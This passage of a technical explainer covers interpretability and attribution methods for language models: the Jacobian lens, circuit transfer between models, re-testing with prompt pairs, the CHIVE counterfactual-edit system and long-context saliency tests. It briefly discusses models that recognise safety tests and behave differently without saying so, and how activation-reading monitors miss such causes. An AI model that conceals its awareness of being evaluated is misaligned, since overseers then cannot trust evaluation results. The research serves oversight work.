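The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, has already been tried on several models, with mixed results. It is a readout tool that turns a model's internal state into a ranked list of words. It is not an attribution method, because it doesn't assign shares of the output to anything, but it raises the same question of whether success on one model carries over to another. The results show how easily a re-test can measure the wrong thing.

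Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define the lens for a state h at a given layer as

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the matrix that converts the model's final state into logits, and norm rescales the state first. J describes how a small change in h affects the final state at the same position and later ones, averaged over about a thousand texts. An older tool, the logit lens, treats h as the final state, which amounts to setting J to the identity matrix.

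The paper's main claim is that the lens finds concepts a model uses on the way to an answer. For one question whose answer was "red", the lens applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. Their lens recovered these words better than the logit lens did on all six sets, though only modestly better on two. It was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. They regard this as a feature because they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output.

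Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the lens with two colleagues on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but not on poetry or arithmetic. On questions that need two facts in sequence, replacing the intermediate concept had some effect, but replacing the answer always worked better, so the test didn't clearly isolate an intermediate step.

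Nanda considers the core claims replicated and suggests that the failures may come from mistakes in the experiment or from a weaker model. Both explanations are reasonable, and the second is a problem for re-tests in general. If Qwen doesn't compute an intermediate result, no lens should find it there. Nanda therefore recommends writing test questions that the new model can answer without writing out its reasoning.

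Another result of the replication depends on Qwen's vocabulary. The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens's output when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar concepts that the lens can't identify.

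A post on an online forum concluded that the Jacobian lens doesn't work on GPT-2. The logit lens beat it at all 11 layers examined in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens was ahead by a single place in the ranking. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 barely changed the result.

The main comparison, however, measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that their lens does worse on this measure, so the result on GPT-2 agrees with theirs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws the same distinction between older lenses, which mainly estimate the next token, and the Jacobian lens, which describes how a state influences the model's outputs.

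The post's other measurement is harder to dismiss because it covered tokens up to five positions ahead, and the Jacobian lens's definition includes effects on later positions. The lens did worse there too. But the next words in a text need not be the concepts the model uses to work something out. A test of the paper's claim would need questions that GPT-2 can answer and that have a known intermediate step. The post had none, and whether the lens finds such steps in GPT-2 remains open.

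The choice of GPT-2 may also have helped the logit lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier work found the logit lens fails entirely on some other models, including BLOOM and OPT. A comparison on one of those models might have favoured the newer tool.

The post contains a useful warning about scoring. Keeping only the largest 1% of the values in J made the Jacobian lens win at seven layers, but the top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler, which rank well because they are common in any text.

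Two other studies show what a tester may need to adapt. The public lens for Gemma was fitted to the base model, so *Silent Dissent* (2026) fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version and kept the old one as a secondary check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a model would produce a particular marker. Anthropic's version of the readout had a median AUC of 0.53 over four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. Extending the list of words raised it to 0.72. The first result alone would have made the lens look useless on that model, although much of the problem was the word list.

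### What does carry over

The best evidence that findings can transfer between models is about mechanisms. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many checkpoints during training. They used four tasks, including the name task described earlier and a choice between "is" and "are". For each model and checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

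The same kinds of attention head appeared in models of different sizes after similar amounts of training. Heads that copy the correct name, for example, emerged after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The circuits were also larger in larger models.

This consistency helps a tester decide what to look for in a new model, but the tester still has to locate the relevant heads and check the sign of their effects, since both can differ between models. In GPT-2, heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance on the name task. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that heads of this type help, because they make the wrong name less likely. A correct attribution would therefore give such a head a negative score in GPT-2 and its counterpart in Pythia a positive one.

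The Pythia models also share their training data and general design, and the tasks are simple. Evidence from other settings is more mixed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) studied two models that process computer code and found circuits for the same concepts in both, but at different depths. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) transferred circuits between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The transferred circuits worked far better than random ones, but less reliably than circuits used in their original model, especially when the circuits were small.

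A change of wording can matter as much as a change of model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which Qwen 2.5 7B has to keep track of which items belong together. A circuit found on one variant of the task recovered only 39% of the model's behaviour on another variant, while that variant's own circuit recovered 93%.

Rankings of attribution methods can carry over between related models. Edin and colleagues compared six BERT and RoBERTa models on longer Yelp reviews. In all six, DecompX, a method that traces each token's contribution through every part of a transformer, beat attention, Integrated Gradients and LIME on comprehensiveness. LIME also scored near-perfectly on single planted tokens for both the LSTM and BERT. A method that does well on one model is therefore worth trying first on a similar one.

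Measured effects transfer best between closely related models. In the study by Chlenski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest agreement on the effects of removing sentences, at 0.83. Their answers agreed at 0.96, so even these two models were slightly less alike in what drove their answers than in the answers themselves.

An open model can sometimes stand in for a closed one, too. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, 82% of the guesses were right, compared with 63% for a count of shared words. On the other prompts, only 47% were right. Attention patterns didn't help in choosing a stand-in, because they agreed closely across the open models (0.90) but explained almost none of the variation in measured effects.

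### A short re-test

A tester who has already built and checked a set of prompt pairs can reuse most of the work on a new model or version. The re-test needs these steps:

1. Split every pair into tokens with the new model's tokenizer. Replace pairs whose prompts now differ in length or whose answers no longer start with different tokens.
2. Run the swaps and the harmless rewordings again, and report how many pairs drop out of the search for misses because the new model doesn't clearly respond to the swap.
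3. Refit anything that someone fitted to the old model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a lens. Check that the reference input still makes sense, since GPT-2, for example, has no mask token.
4. Fix the settings, then score the method, random rankings and a simple program that doesn't use the model, all on the same pairs.
5. Where the weights are available, fine-tune a copy with planted words. Include a case in which the label depends on two words together, because a method that finds single words may fail there.

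Twenty independent pairs are enough to detect a large change in the failure rate. Suppose the method failed on 5% of pairs in the old model, and the tester decides in advance that four or more failures in 20 count as a warning. If the failure rate is still 5%, the chance of a false warning is about 2%. If the rate has risen to 30%, the test will give a warning about 89% of the time.

Small changes are much harder to detect. If the failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the same test gives a warning only about 13% of the time. A re-test of this size can therefore justify continuing to use a method for rough guidance, but someone who needs to know that the failure rate is still low has to run the full set of pairs again.

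## From short constructed pairs to long, real prompts

The trophy prompt has 18 words, and the tester knows which one to change. Someone investigating a real failure may have a 1,000-word prompt, an answer several paragraphs long, and no idea which part of the prompt caused the problem.

Testing a long prompt by swapping every word is slow and produces false positives. A 1,000-word prompt takes 1,000 runs for single words and about 500,000 for pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of the single swaps would look significant even if none of them mattered. The cause may also be a whole phrase, or an instruction that the prompt repeats, in which case no single swap changes much.

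The logit difference compares two tokens at one position, but a long answer has hundreds of positions, and its later tokens depend on its earlier ones. In a conversation, one reply may summarise a document and a later reply may draw on that summary. *Tokengeist* (2026) tested attribution on 685 such conversations with annotated sources. Attribution in a single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, while tracing back one turn at a time found 82% to 94%.

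Chatbots also usually sample their answers, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and the tester has to measure how often a behaviour occurs. If it occurs half the time and the tester collects 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the tester can reliably detect only large effects.

### Finding causes with automated edits

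Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a system for finding causes in long prompts. It came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme in August 2026, and its name, CHIVE, stands for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
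2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** Opus runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the yes/no question for every response.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and CHIVE discards the weaker investigations.

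One investigation concerned a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The experiments traced the mistake to the parameter names:

| Parameter names | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
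| a, b | 3% |

This resembles the earlier case of a model that needs both words. Changing either name alone lowers the error rate by 70 or 80 points, and changing both lowers it by 83, so leave-one-out scores would add up to almost twice the joint effect. Other edits ruled out rival explanations. For example, the error was just as common when the function appeared without the rest of the script.

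Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured results, not the written explanations, because a language model wrote the explanations and many probably miss something. They turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, since Opus selected them for testing.

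An explanation is good if it helps an observer tell true claims from false ones. A prompt pair tests an attribution in much the same way, except that the observer predicts only whether an effect is large.

For Gemma, filtering and balancing reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The filters removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose effect disappeared when another agent redid them. The last filter partly substitutes for a paraphrase comparison. The filters also favour behaviour with a clear cause, but the main results were similar without them.

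### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, which are its internal values. The first was a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature. The second was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The third was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary text.

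A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for claims about Gemma.

| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
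| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with claims about Qwen3-8B, or when the predictor could use them more often. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

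The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's text stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common for true claims than for false ones (47% against 30%), but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

Some outputs were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led to the predictor's incorrect answer that the default setting didn't matter.

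None of the three tools is an attribution method. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching because it comes close to running the experiment itself, and they didn't test gradients or relevance propagation. Their result shows that finding a concept inside a model is weak evidence that the concept caused a behaviour, but it leaves open whether a heat-map over the prompt would be useful.

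The same kinds of tool have done better on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. The 2026 Transformer Circuits Thread paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders reports that they helped agents investigate such a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves concepts that stand out because they appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas an ordinary part of the prompt usually causes natural behaviour. Tests that use planted words to evaluate attribution methods may be too easy for a similar reason.

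It was unclear whether the activations lacked the causal information or the tools failed to extract it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence for the latter. In both models tested, a simple probe on the activations could detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but text from a natural-language autoencoder, an activation oracle or the logit lens conveyed little of this information. The probe needs labelled examples of the cause, so it doesn't help when the cause is unknown.

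Samuel Marks, a CHIVE co-author, commented under the forum version of the work, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that the test was fair and lowered his confidence in the tools, but did not cover their most promising use. He expects them to help most where nobody can write a suitable edit, such as when a model behaves well because it has recognised a safety test but doesn't mention it. This defence is reasonable, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to check whether a tool is right.

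In the same discussion, a reader asked whether the tools had suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones. The paper's figures suggest that missed causes did much of the harm. When the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer about an edit that mattered, 82% of the changes were towards "no effect".

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. This affects Anthropic's safety reports, which often use the tools.

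### Training models to predict the edits

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. For each claim, the model saw one of its own conversations and had to say whether a given edit would change what it had done.

On investigations left out of the training, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also improved on prompts with a planted hint, which the training had not targeted. In one test, users described a personal dispute and added their own opinion of who was in the wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of cases where it hadn't. The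 larger model rarely gave this answer even after training, and did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

These gains don't show that the models can observe their own workings. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen itself did. Both models had probably learned how Qwen tends to behave.

Training the models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but they often made specific, confident claims that were wrong, which misled stronger models.

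*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later ran CHIVE on Qwen3.6-27B with 4,000 prompts to produce training data. It collected only 10 responses per prompt, so its measured rates are less precise than those in CHIVE's evaluation.

### Explaining a single wrong token

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* reduces a long answer to a choice between two tokens. Tan and colleagues collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MATH for mathematics, EvalPlus for programming, and GAIA2 for agents that use apps. Four language models voted on the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the result. Tan and colleagues then chose a better token for the same position and applied AttnLRP, the form of relevance propagation described earlier, to

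D = logit(wrong token) − logit(better token)

Most failures don't fit this format. Only about 14% of them passed the selection on IFEval, 15% on GAIA2, 20% on EvalPlus and 36% on MATH, mainly because many had no suitable better token. The findings apply to failures that depend on one identifiable token.

One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have been better. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score, meaning that it favoured "and" over the comma. It did in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

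Across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, the heat-map alone explained the failure in 34 of 57 cases. Tracing the relevance through the model's layers explained some of the others, but many MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had to give the next digit of 1.0175²⁰ ≈ 1.4, and it preferred 0 to the correct 1. The mistake was probably in the calculation itself, which a heat-map over the prompt can't show.

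These counts measure plausibility, because two people decided by inspection whether each heat-map explained the failure. At first they agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed their criteria, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%.

A masking test on 60 failures is closer to a test of faithfulness. Masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-ranked tokens was enough to stop the wrong token from being the model's first choice, compared with 2.0 for CP-LRP and 3.7 for plain gradients. This suggests that relevance propagation ranks tokens better than gradients do, but without a figure for random tokens, we can't tell how much of the effect came from damaging the prompt.

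Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B. The larger models corrected most of them, and in those cases the scores on the instructions became clearly negative. Where the larger models also failed, the scores barely changed. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models succeed for the right reasons. But the scores explain D, and D had fallen too, so some of this shift was to be expected.

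A prompt pair could test the claim more directly. If Qwen3-4B responds to the ban on commas and Qwen3-0.6B ignores it, replacing "commas" with "hyphens" should raise D much more in the larger model.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the method gives useful information about some failures but does not apply in every case. They suggest extending it to whole phrases or reasoning steps, because many errors build up gradually.

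### A decisive sentence in a long text

With real failures, nobody knows what a correct heat-map would look like. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, avoid this problem by hiding a made-up fact in irrelevant text. The paper appeared in the main proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In its example, the hidden sentence gives "Yin" as the password to "the zone of Hagazin", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. After checking that the model answers correctly, Zhang and colleagues calculate

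hit ratio = (score on the system prompt, hidden sentence and question) / (total score)

The table gives the results for Mistral 7B as percentages. ABO, Zhang and colleagues' own method, finds how much extra attention each token should receive to make the answer more likely, while keeping the total small.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
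| Length of the gradient | 10.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| TDD (token distributions) | 13.3 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| TokenSHAP (Shapley values) | 15.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| AtMan (changes to attention) | 20.2 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| AT2 (linear model) | 20.4 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method assigned more than 94% of its score to irrelevant text, often to punctuation and common words such as "the". Even ABO assigned about 85% of its score to irrelevant text. Results were slightly worse when the hidden answer had several tokens.

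Much of the fall in hit ratio, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in long texts, comes from the added irrelevant text. The relevant parts contain about 72 tokens at every length, while the irrelevant text grows from about 930 tokens to 9,930. With AT2, the average relevant token scored about 3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about 8 times as much at 10,000. The hit ratio still fell because so many irrelevant tokens each received a small score. Those scores make the heat-map hard to read, but the lower hit ratio doesn't mean that the ranking got worse.

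Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues deleted the 95% of tokens with the lowest scores from long question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B then answered 36% of the questions correctly with AT2's ranking, 51% with ABO's, and none with a baseline that scores every token equally.

A program could also get a hit ratio of 100% without finding the hidden sentence, by highlighting only the final question. Changing "Yin" to "Vin" in the hidden sentence would fix this, because the tester could confirm that the answer changes and then check the score the program gives that word.

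Pramanik and colleagues ran a related test on 2,000 prompts that each combine two passages, and measured how much of the score fell on the passage containing the answer. That passage always came second, which gives an advantage to methods biased towards late tokens.

### What short pairs can predict

None of these studies scored the same attribution methods on both one-word pairs and long, real prompts, so we have no direct measure of how well results on one predict results on the other. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts's method for training models to write more faithful reasoning, which gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

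A failure on short pairs is probably more informative than a pass. For example, gradient × input may miss the changed word because a model rescales its embeddings, and the same rescaling happens in long prompts. A method that passes may still fail on a long prompt, which adds distracting text, repeated cues and words that act together.

A tester could place the trophy pair after 500, 2,000 and 10,000 tokens of unrelated text, then measure the effect of the swap again at each length and check whether "big" still outranks words that matter less. If the effect stayed the same but the ranking got worse, the attribution method would be at fault, whereas a smaller effect would mean that the model was using the word less.

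CHIVE's published experiments could provide the next step, since they include thousands of edits to real prompts with measured effects. To apply an attribution method, the tester would need a single number in place of the behaviour's rate, such as

D = log p(a response with the behaviour) − log p(a response without it)

Two responses differ in many ways besides the behaviour being tested, so the tester would have to average over several pairs. The scores on the edited words should then be larger for edits that changed the behaviour than for edits that didn't. Longer passages tend to have larger total scores, so the tester would also have to compare each edited passage with random passages of the same length.
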